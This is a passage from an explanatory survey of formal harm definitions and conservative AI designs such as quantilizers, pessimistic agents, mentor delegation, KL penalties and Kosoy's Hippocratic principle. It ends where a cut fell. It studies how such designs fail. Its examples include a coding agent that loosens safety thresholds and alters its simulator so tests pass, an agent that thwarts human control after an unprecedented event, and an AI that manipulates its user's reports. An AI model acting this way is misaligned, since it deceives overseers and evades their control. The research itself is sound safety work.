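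If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the harm to the patient who died on treatment 2 is 0.5. The expected harm of a treatment is its average harm over everyone who might receive it. The figures below are for 100 patients.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
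| Die, but would have recovered untreated | – | 0 | 10 |
| Expected harm per patient | – | 0 | 0.1 |

Both treatments save a net 30 lives, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make the agent more careful, they have it maximize *U* − λ*h*, where *h* is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

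This has the same structure as the impact penalties. Relative reachability also uses the term max(0, …), but applies it to the agent's options instead of a person's well-being.

A second example compares harm aversion with caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. A variance-averse assistant either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on how averse it is. It never makes the trade, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. If λ is above about 12, a harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, and if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. Someone still has to choose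 λ, as with the weight on an impact penalty.

### Why rewarding good outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that adding penalties to outcomes is not a reliable way to avoid counterfactuals. For example, a designer might add an extra penalty for deaths on treatment 2, so that the agent prefers treatment 1 without working out what would have happened otherwise.

Their theorem covers every *factual objective*, meaning any score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action would serve the person at least as well on average while causing less expected harm. The theorem requires a default action, at least two other actions, and a person who cares enough about outcomes that the best result of each action beats the worst result of every other. Under these conditions, for any factual objective, the way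 actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent maximizing that objective may choose strictly harmful actions. Retraining the agent in the changed environment doesn't help if its objective stays the same. An agent that maximizes *U* − λ*h*, with any λ above 0, never chooses a strictly harmful action.

For example, suppose the disease changes so that treatment 1 now kills 10 in 100 patients who would have lived, treatment 2 kills no such patients, and both still have an 80% recovery rate. An agent with the extra penalty for deaths under treatment 2 still chooses treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one.

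The theorem proves that such a change exists, not that it is likely. It also matters only to people who care about the difference between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because its deaths are due to the disease rather than the doctor. But a patient who wants only to survive has the same 80% chance either way. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, support an alternative in which a treatment is harmful only if it lowers expected utility across the population, so neither treatment counts as harmful.

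### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces symptoms. Utility was the reduction in symptoms and the default was a dose of zero, so the drug harmed a patient if their symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without it.

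The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm. Lowering the dose could cut expected harm by half with a 0.2% loss of effect, or by 90% with a 2% loss.

They then tested an agent that avoids variance instead of harm. In the original model, it also chose lower doses. But when they changed the model so that results varied widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses, the agent chose doses that were both less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect.

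These are calculations on a fitted model, not results from patients who received the adjusted doses. The utility function ignores the drug's side effects, which many patients would count as harm. The harm figures also depend on how the model links a patient's outcome with treatment to their outcome without it, and no trial can observe both for the same patient.

### Choosing the default action

The default action solves the golf-club problem, but only with information from outside the formula. If Batman has no duty to give Robin the clubs, the default is to keep them. His actual choice matches the default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues contrast this with a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for. There the default is to hand them over, so the clerk has harmed the customer. The physical facts could be the same in both cases, so choosing the default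 requires knowing people's obligations.

Preemption requires another choice. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. The basic formula gives zero harm because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues therefore allow the user of the formula to exclude some causal paths, in this case the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Eve then stays inactive in the comparison case where Alice doesn't steal the clubs, so Bob keeps them there and Alice's theft counts as harm.

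They admit that no general rule determines which paths to exclude. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The same equations describe both cases, but most people would say Alice harmed Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting. To get both answers, the modeller has to exclude the effect on Eve in the robbery and include it in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to produce the desired result.

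### Contrastive causation and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. In their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

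To test the second condition, one switches to the alternative action and may hold other variables at their actual values. In Bradley's example, the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If one removes the heart attack but holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

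In the golf-club case, the default is Robin's utility without clubs. Robin is not below it, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and Batman, a professional golfer, has bought him new clubs every season, the default is higher and Batman has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

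*A Causal Analysis of Harm* adds a test for *strict harm*, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. In its example, a self-driving car on a highway will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the system doesn't alert the driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob's utility from hitting the fence is 0.5, compared with 1 for no injury and 0 for hitting the stationary car.

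If the default is no injury, the car harmed Bob. Whether it strictly harmed him depends on which alternatives the model includes. The manufacturer includes only "do nothing", which would have been worse, so there is no strict harm. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him, and adding that option makes it strict harm. Beckers and colleagues don't intend the definition to settle this dispute, but to show exactly what the two sides disagree about.

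### A case where the two definitions differ

The two definitions can differ on whether treatment 1 causes harm. Of 100 patients who take it, 20 die. All 20 would have died untreated, so with no treatment as the default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm. But 16 of the 20 had no allergy and would have lived on treatment 2. If the default utility is survival and treatment 2 is among the alternatives, treatment 1 harmed those 16 by Beckers and colleagues' definition.

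Treatment 2 also kills 20 patients, and 16 of them would have lived on treatment 1. The two treatments therefore harm the same number of people, and the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture disappears. They object that when a medicine works less well than another for some patients, people usually call it less effective, not harmful. Comparing each patient's result with that of the best possible treatment makes more sense for a doctor who can tell in advance who is allergic.

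Beckers and colleagues could get the other answer by leaving the competing treatment out of the model. If "no treatment" is the only alternative, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 people.

The inputs also matter in a case that Beckers and colleagues raise against defining harm relative to a default action. A doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor followed them, so the harm under this definition is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally right action. To find out whether the drug itself did harm, one should compare it with no drug.

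Another of their examples is harder to settle by changing the default. An officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues' test allows us to suppose that the officer attempts the rescue while the second sharpshooter still does nothing, in which case the soldier survives. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues' basic formula assigns the officer's decision zero harm.

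### Ranking outcomes is not enough

When there are more than two options, a designer can't always replace a full utility function with a ranking of outcomes, such as cure above illness and illness above death. Sawant and Stensrud show this with the following invented trial results for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
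| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without them. Sawant and Stensrud count how many patients would do better on one option than on another. At least half do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who follows the first two comparisons in turn ends up choosing weak antibiotics, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

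The circle appears because the count treats a tiny loss and a huge one alike. Richens and colleagues' formula weights each loss by its size. With one fixed default, it gives every option a single score, so it can't produce a circle. But it requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, and changing those differences can reverse the result. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics have the highest expected utility and no treatment has the lowest. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the options is reversed, even though the outcomes are ranked the same way.

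### Can an observer tell whether an agent is harmful?

A trial shows how many patients recover on each treatment, but not which of them would have recovered without it. If 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, because the 20 in 100 who die on the treatment might all have died anyway or might all have lived without it. This range is the same for both of Richens and colleagues' treatments, so the expected harms of 0 and 0.1 that they report come from their assumptions about robustness, resistance and allergy, not from recovery rates.

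*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the same limit applies to an observer trying to infer from an AI system's behaviour how much harm it believes it causes. The paper assumes that the system chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will be best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. It also assumes that the observer can see the situation, the decision and the result as often as they like.

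Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two internal models the AI could have, which agree on everything an observer could see in training. After training, the AI treats patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. According to one model, treatment A succeeds 80% of the time and treatment B 20%. According to the other, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

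Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour sets upper and lower limits on how much harm it believes its decisions cause. An AI that knows the recovery rates for treatment 2 might believe that the treatment kills nobody who would have lived, or that it kills 20 such patients in every 100 treated. We can infer even less from behaviour about whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well in a different group. Whatever the AI does, it could believe its decisions are perfectly fair.

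These are mathematical results about idealized agents. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has learned a slightly different goal, the range of possible beliefs widens. An inspector checking whether an AI follows a counterfactual do-no-harm rule would therefore need evidence about its internal model as well as a record of good behaviour.

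### Which inputs need a model of someone's values?

| Input | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues | Possible without a model of anyone's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Required | Required | Largely |
| Alternatives | One default action | Every action in the model | Yes, if the list is simply what the agent can do |
| Default | An action | A level of utility | An action can be; a level of utility cannot |
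| Effects to count | Optional choice of causal paths | Set by the test for causation | Only if the same rule applies to every case |
| Utility function | Required | Required | No |

A causal model describes how the world works, so an agent could in principle learn one without knowing what anybody wants. Experiments alone may leave parts of the model undetermined, as the recovery rates do. People's values can also affect which variables the model includes. For example, the model of the two treatments records only whether patients live or die, so blinding a survivor would not count as harm.

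A designer can make the default action value-free by always using "do nothing". This gives the expected answer for the golf clubs but the wrong one for the shop clerk, because it ignores what people owe each other. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends counterfactual harm to decisions made over time, instead compares an action with one that does worse on average and counts the people for whom the first action turns out worse. This removes the need to decide what anyone is obliged to do, but somebody still has to say what counts as a better result.

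A default utility needs more information about people, because it is a point on somebody's scale of well-being and depends on what that person is entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it and say that reasonable people may disagree about the choice. They usually use the affected person's utility function, but might use a parent's view of what is good for a child when the parent refuses the child ice cream.

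Both definitions require a utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that an outsider can calculate how much harm an agent does, even if the agent pursues some other objective and knows nothing of the user's preferences. But an agent that is supposed to avoid harm has to estimate the utility function or get it from someone. The estimate can be crude. For example, a designer can assign 1 to survival and 0 to death without asking any patients, and few patients would object. In most other settings people disagree more, and the tuberculosis example shows that even people who rank the outcomes the same way can reach opposite conclusions about treatment.

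A designer who wanted to remove values completely could replace utility with something neutral, such as the number of states a person can still reach. The formula would then be close to relative reachability, but would measure the person's options instead of the agent's. Under this formula, a robot would do harm by locking its user out of the kitchen, but not by reading the user's diary and putting it back.

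## Can caution stand in for a definition of harm?

Both formal definitions of harm require a utility function for the person affected. A designer who doesn't have one can leave harm undefined and limit how far the agent departs from conduct that people already tolerate. This strategy is called conservatism. It differs from AUP (sometimes called "conservative agency"), which limits changes in what the agent could achieve. A conservative agent usually copies or consults someone the designer trusts, or stays close to that person's behavior.

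### Quantilizers

An agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if doing so is profitable and the utility function omits the damage. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the *quantilizer* to make such extreme strategies less likely. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designer supplies a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction φ and picks one of them at random.

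Suppose a person crossing a room is equally likely to take any of 1,000 routes, and only the fastest one goes through a vase, so the person breaks the vase 0.1% of the time. An agent that maximizes speed always breaks it. A quantilizer with φ at 1% picks at random from the ten fastest routes, so it breaks the vase 10% of the time.

A quantilizer that samples from the top φ fraction of a trusted base distribution never makes an action more than 1/φ times as likely as it was in that distribution. If the base distribution does harm with probability ε, the quantilizer does harm with probability at most ε/φ. The same factor limits expected harm, so sampling from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as following the base distribution.

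This bound holds for every definition of harm, including ones nobody has thought of. If one housekeeper in 10,000 would read an employer's diary, a robot that samples from the top 1% of what housekeepers do will read it at most 1% of the time. AUP with random goals would hardly discourage the robot from reading the diary. But although a designer can run a quantilizer without defining harm, finding out whether it is safe requires deciding what counts as harm and checking that people do it rarely enough for ε to be small.

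Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm. If the designer knows only the average harm of the trusted policy, all of it might come from a single action, and an agent that makes any action much more likely could have picked that one. The agent scores highest within the limit by making the best-scoring actions as likely as the limit allows and never taking the rest.

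An agent that aims for a "good enough" result lacks this protection, because it might reach its target by building a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer is unlikely to build such an agent if people rarely would.

### Where the bound weakens

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Ryan Carey (2019) examines what the quantilizer guarantee assumes by splitting true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. Quantilizers give the best guarantee when the hidden part has an upper limit, so actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better.

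A low average hidden harm across people's actions is not enough to make a quantilizer safe. Suppose 90% of what people do has an unrecorded benefit of 1 and the other 10% does unrecorded harm of 9. The average is zero, so people look harmless. If the harmful actions score highest, a quantilizer with φ at 10% chooses only those, and its average hidden harm is 9. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, copying people exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee.

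Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car earned reward for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for a score it could run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. They beat the agents that maximized the flawed reward on all three tasks. They beat imitation of all the recordings only on the hopping task, and the margin was clear only when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and on pinball, which was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

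The bound also covers only one choice. If a person does harm on 0.1% of days, the chance of harm over 100 days is about 10%. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with φ at 1% could do harm on 10% of days, which would make harm within 100 days almost certain. The bound is even weaker when harm takes several steps. If a disaster requires three unusual steps and a person takes each one 1% of the time, the person causes it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks each step from the top 1% could cause it every time, because the bound grows from 1/φ to 1/φ³.

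The designer can restore the original bound by treating the whole sequence as one action and sampling from the top 1% of complete plans. The agent then has much less room to outperform people, because it gets a single hundredfold adjustment for the entire job. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

For short answers, a program can draw 100 candidates from the base distribution and keep the best, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely. Longer tasks are harder, and one participant in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

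### Planning for the worst plausible world

A quantilizer limits unusual actions even when the agent knows exactly what those actions will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious only about what it doesn't know. The agent keeps several *world models*, which are competing accounts of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. To plan, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, say 95%, and picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

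Suppose a cleaning agent considers two models. In the first, which has 70% probability, a new solvent earns a reward of 0.95. In the second, the solvent damages the floor and earns 0.1. Soap earns 0.6 in both. The solvent has the higher average reward, at about 0.70, but a 95% pessimistic agent includes both models and uses soap. A 60% pessimistic agent considers only the first model and uses the solvent.

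Such an agent would never learn anything new by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a known safe policy that can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent estimates the reward the mentor would get in a world model drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. The agent lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

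The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the one to cause such an event for the first time, even if nobody has described the event or recognized it as bad. The probability that the agent respects this precedent throughout its life is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)/(*c* · *w*)

Here *p* is the share of belief the agent plans for, and *w* is the probability it initially gave the true world model. Cohen and Hutter define *c* using a "doom" model that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. The number *c* is the doom model's initial probability divided by the true model's.

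The proof depends on these two models being indistinguishable before the event. Their relative probabilities therefore stay fixed, and if *p* is high enough, the doom model remains among those the agent plans for. Any plan that causes the event immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else, or lets the mentor act if every option is worth zero. If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, this refutes that doom model, and the agent can treat the event as familiar.

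The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs *p* to be 99.99999%. With *p* at 95%, the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true model. Raising *w* to 0.5 lowers the required *p* to 99.9995%. More complicated events will usually have a smaller *c* and need more pessimism.

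The theorem also assumes that the agent's list includes both the true world model and the doom models. In the general case, no computer could run the agent. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefit.

They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The agent doesn't just copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The agent, however pessimistic, takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

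The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it discourages the agent from being the first to cure a disease as much as from being the first to start an epidemic. It also doesn't protect against repeats of past harms or against the mentor's mistakes.

### Asking for help

Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only as time goes to infinity. Researchers usually want a *regret bound*, which limits how much reward an agent loses compared with some benchmark policy while it is still learning. Most regret bounds assume either that the environment resets regularly or that it contains no *traps*, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. Suppose two doors look identical and one opens onto a cliff. An agent that learns only by trying doors can't do well both when the left door is fatal and when the right one is, but it could find out which door is safe by asking one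 question of someone who knows the building.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for environments with traps by letting the agent delegate some actions to an outside advisor. The algorithm samples a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs, and a separate routine decides which actions to delegate. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance to suit the discount factor. Kosoy later proposed the Hippocratic principle, which judges harm by the user's own expectations.

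*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Ordinary learning algorithms maximize a sum, so later successes can make up for an early mistake. With a product, a single zero makes the total zero regardless of later payoffs, and small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

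Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also found an exception. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent that can ask for help can learn that policy even when mistakes are fatal. Their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking for help both approach zero over time.

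How long the agent must keep asking questions depends on the mentor's policy. Suppose the mentor always follows one of 1,000 known rules, and the agent asks whenever the rules it hasn't yet excluded disagree. Each answer excludes at least one rule, so the agent asks at most 999 questions and never acts differently from the mentor. If the mentor's answer in each new situation were unrelated to earlier answers, the agent would have to keep asking forever.

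### Staying close to a base policy

Developers of language models already use a form of conservatism. They start with a *base policy*, usually a model trained to predict text, then train it further to earn reward while penalizing it for moving too far from where it started. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the standard objective:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

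Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from a program that checks answers. Many training methods only approximate the objective, however.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the base policy π₀ is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions that π takes. If the new policy always takes an action that the base policy takes once in 1,000 times, the divergence is about 10 bits. If the base policy would never take that action, the divergence is infinite.

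The best policy under this objective multiplies the base probability of each answer by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the multiplier depends on the rewards, the designer can't set one limit on it for every task, as they could with a quantilizer. Suppose β is 0.1, a harmful answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. The harmful answer's weight is multiplied by about 22,000, so if the base policy gives that answer once in a million times, the new policy gives it about 2% of the time.

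### When the base policy is only a prediction

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to a model of a trusted person and still do things the person never would. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5% because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Training penalises a predictor heavily for ruling out things people do, but much less for giving some probability to things they would never do.

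Their main theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian predictor, which gives some weight to every program that could describe how people behave, and more weight to shorter programs. For each program that imitates people, another imitates them until some event happens and then does whatever maximizes reward. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data on human behaviour can favour one over the other. The predictor must therefore keep giving the second program some weight.

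Suppose that adding "after the first power cut, maximize reward" makes the program 20 bits longer. The predictor then assigns this behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent could wait for the power cut and then pursue reward by any means, including thwarting human control, and its total divergence would be at most about 20 bits. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the agent's divergence below 20 bits for its entire lifetime.

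Cohen and Hutter's pessimism theorem uses almost the same construction. In both proofs, a model matches the evidence until something new happens, and then its predictions change. A pessimistic agent avoids the event because such models predict that it could go badly. But the same models can give more freedom to an agent that stays close to a predictor, since it only has to find behaviour that the predictor hasn't ruled out.

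More training data helps very little. It makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to how developers of self-driving cars struggle with unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person, a 1% limit on total variation distance lets an agent spend 1% of its time doing something that person would never do.

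The theorem describes a predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. The base model rarely gave very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports most of the argument, but it doesn't confirm that near-optimal strategies are simple in practice, an assumption required for the theorem's most worrying conclusion.

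Cohen and colleagues propose changing the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The base policy would be an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do, so the agent would have no uncertainty to exploit. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is too demanding to compute, and they had no way to test it.

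### Limiting what the agent can do

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a different argument for keeping an agent near a base policy in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed *consequentialist* objective, which scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since a clumsy agent would struggle even to get its code accepted.

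The designer could correct this objective once somebody noticed the problem, but Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a safe objective must contain a huge amount of information about what the designer wants. Fully describing one safe outcome for a business's coding agent might take terabytes. That outcome may also be unattainable, so the objective needs fallbacks, perhaps millions or billions of them.

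The first version of the proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes together but still assumes that the groups are unrelated. These assumptions are the weakest part of the argument, because people's preferences about different outcomes are often related. Someone who dislikes blackouts in one city will almost certainly dislike them in another.

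Marklund and colleagues discuss keeping an agent close to a base policy and stopping its training early, two existing ways to limit its capabilities. Both can be seen as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer provides, some objective and penalty strength will lead the agent to do better, on average, than any policy chosen in ignorance. The result requires that some of the best policies chosen in ignorance turn out better than others.

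Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify which objective or penalty the designer should use, so Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about skipping past the safe range remains. Its base policy picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues compare such a policy to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A language model is very different because it has learned a great deal about the world from a large body of human writing, so the result doesn't show that staying close to such a model is safe.

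Limiting an agent's capabilities also limits its usefulness. One proposed alternative is for the agent to keep learning after deployment what people want, through feedback on its behaviour, questions about uncertain outcomes and evidence from its surroundings. This might preserve more of its usefulness, but it replaces caution with a model of the user's values. The proposal also leaves open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

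### Whose conduct sets the standard?

| Method | Standard of safety | Information about people's values |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | What trusted people might do | How rarely they take each action |
| Pessimistic agent | What has already happened, and the mentor's choices | Which new things the mentor is willing to do |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The advisor's actions | Which risks the advisor avoids |
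| Plaut and colleagues' algorithm | The mentor's answers | The mentor's policy for avoiding catastrophe |
| KL penalty on a language model | A model of what people write | What people commonly write, good or bad |
| Goldilocks' Law | Policies chosen in ignorance | None in the base policy; some in the objective |

Most of these methods use information about people's values without anyone having to state those values. A housekeeper who always walks round a vase might do so because it is expensive, because it belonged to someone's grandmother or out of habit. The agent can copy the behaviour without knowing the reason. This is an advantage over impact measures, whose designers have to describe the world in enough detail for the measure to detect the loss of a vase.

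But human behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what is harmless. If trusted cleaners routinely pour solvent down the drain, a quantilizer based on them will treat this as normal. People avoid some actions only because they can't perform them, such as answering 10,000 letters in a minute, and an agent that copies people will avoid these actions too, even if they would be useful. An action that is harmless when one person does it occasionally, such as selling shares, may be dangerous when thousands of copies of an agent do it at once.

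Relying on a mentor's approval instead of their behaviour creates another problem. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out because it is too complicated to stumble upon. Such a mentor is safe to imitate but might approve the plan if a capable agent proposed it.

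## What changes if harm is judged by the user's own expectations?

Vanessa Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle in March 2021. It requires that an AI not make things worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. A conservative agent instead takes a trusted person's conduct or approval as its standard, regardless of what that person expects to result.

Kosoy defends the principle by considering someone who can either run a Hippocratic AI now or leave it off and keep thinking about other designs. If the principle holds, running the AI is at least as good as waiting, judged by what the person believes at the time. She argues that this is the right test because acting rationally means doing what seems best given one's own beliefs.

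### The inequality

In Kosoy's setting, the user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or hands control to the user. The principle requires that

Σ*ᵢ* ζ*ᵢ* · max(0, E*ᵢ*[*Vᵢ*(*T*) | πᵘ*ᵢ*] − E*ᵢ*[*Vᵢ*(*T*) | πᵃ]) ≤ ε

- Each *i* is a possible universe, with its own account of how the world works, how the user behaves and what the user values. ζ*ᵢ* is the probability the AI gives to that universe at the outset.
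- πᵘ*ᵢ* is the user's policy in that universe, and πᵃ is the AI's policy.
- *T* is the event that ends the trial, such as a deadline. It must be certain to happen whatever anyone does, and the inequality must hold for every such event.
- *Vᵢ*(*T*) is the value of the resulting state from the user's point of view, and E*ᵢ* averages it over chance events within universe *i*.
- ε is a small tolerance.

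Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the user working alone would achieve a value of 0.6 in both. The AI has a plan that would achieve 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The plan is better on average, at 0.65, but it falls short by 0.2 in the second universe. Because a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another, this shortfall adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the sum, and the plan fails if ε is 0.01.

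Gains and losses within a single universe do cancel. For the treatment that saves 40 patients in 100 and kills 10 who would have recovered, survival rises from 50% to 80%, and there is no shortfall if the patient's robustness and allergy count as chance events within a universe. If each universe instead specifies whether the patient is robust and whether they are allergic, the shortfall is 0.1, which is also the treatment's expected counterfactual harm. The result therefore depends on which unknowns the designer treats as chance and which as uncertainty about the universe.

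The baseline is what the user would have done, so nobody has to define "doing nothing". When an AI takes over a moving car, we compare the result with what would have happened if the driver had kept driving, rather than if nobody were driving.

### Short departures from what the user would do

An AI could satisfy the principle by always handing control to the user. To show that an AI could follow the principle and still be useful, Kosoy sketched a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, for tasks that either succeed or fail, such as building a defence against hostile AI. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives the chances that they will have succeeded or failed by various times if they carry on alone. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, imagines a user who reports a 0.01% chance of succeeding in the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failing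 and a 99.98% chance of still being at work.

At first the AI mostly watches, learning what the user tends to do and which actions lead to better reports later. If it then took over and did whatever raised the reports most, it could raise them while making the task go worse. In Byrnes's example, eating a cannabis brownie makes a user much more optimistic about the task and much less likely to succeed at it, so an AI that maximized her reports would make sure she ate one.

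Restricting the AI to copying what the user does is not enough to prevent harm either. In another of Byrnes's examples, the user plays Russian roulette once and survives, and the AI must not conclude that it can sign her up for more rounds.

Kosoy's solution is to count a manipulated user or a hacked report as a failed task, and to let the AI depart from the user's habits only briefly, in the manner of a quantilizer. With the figures Byrnes uses, one round goes as follows:

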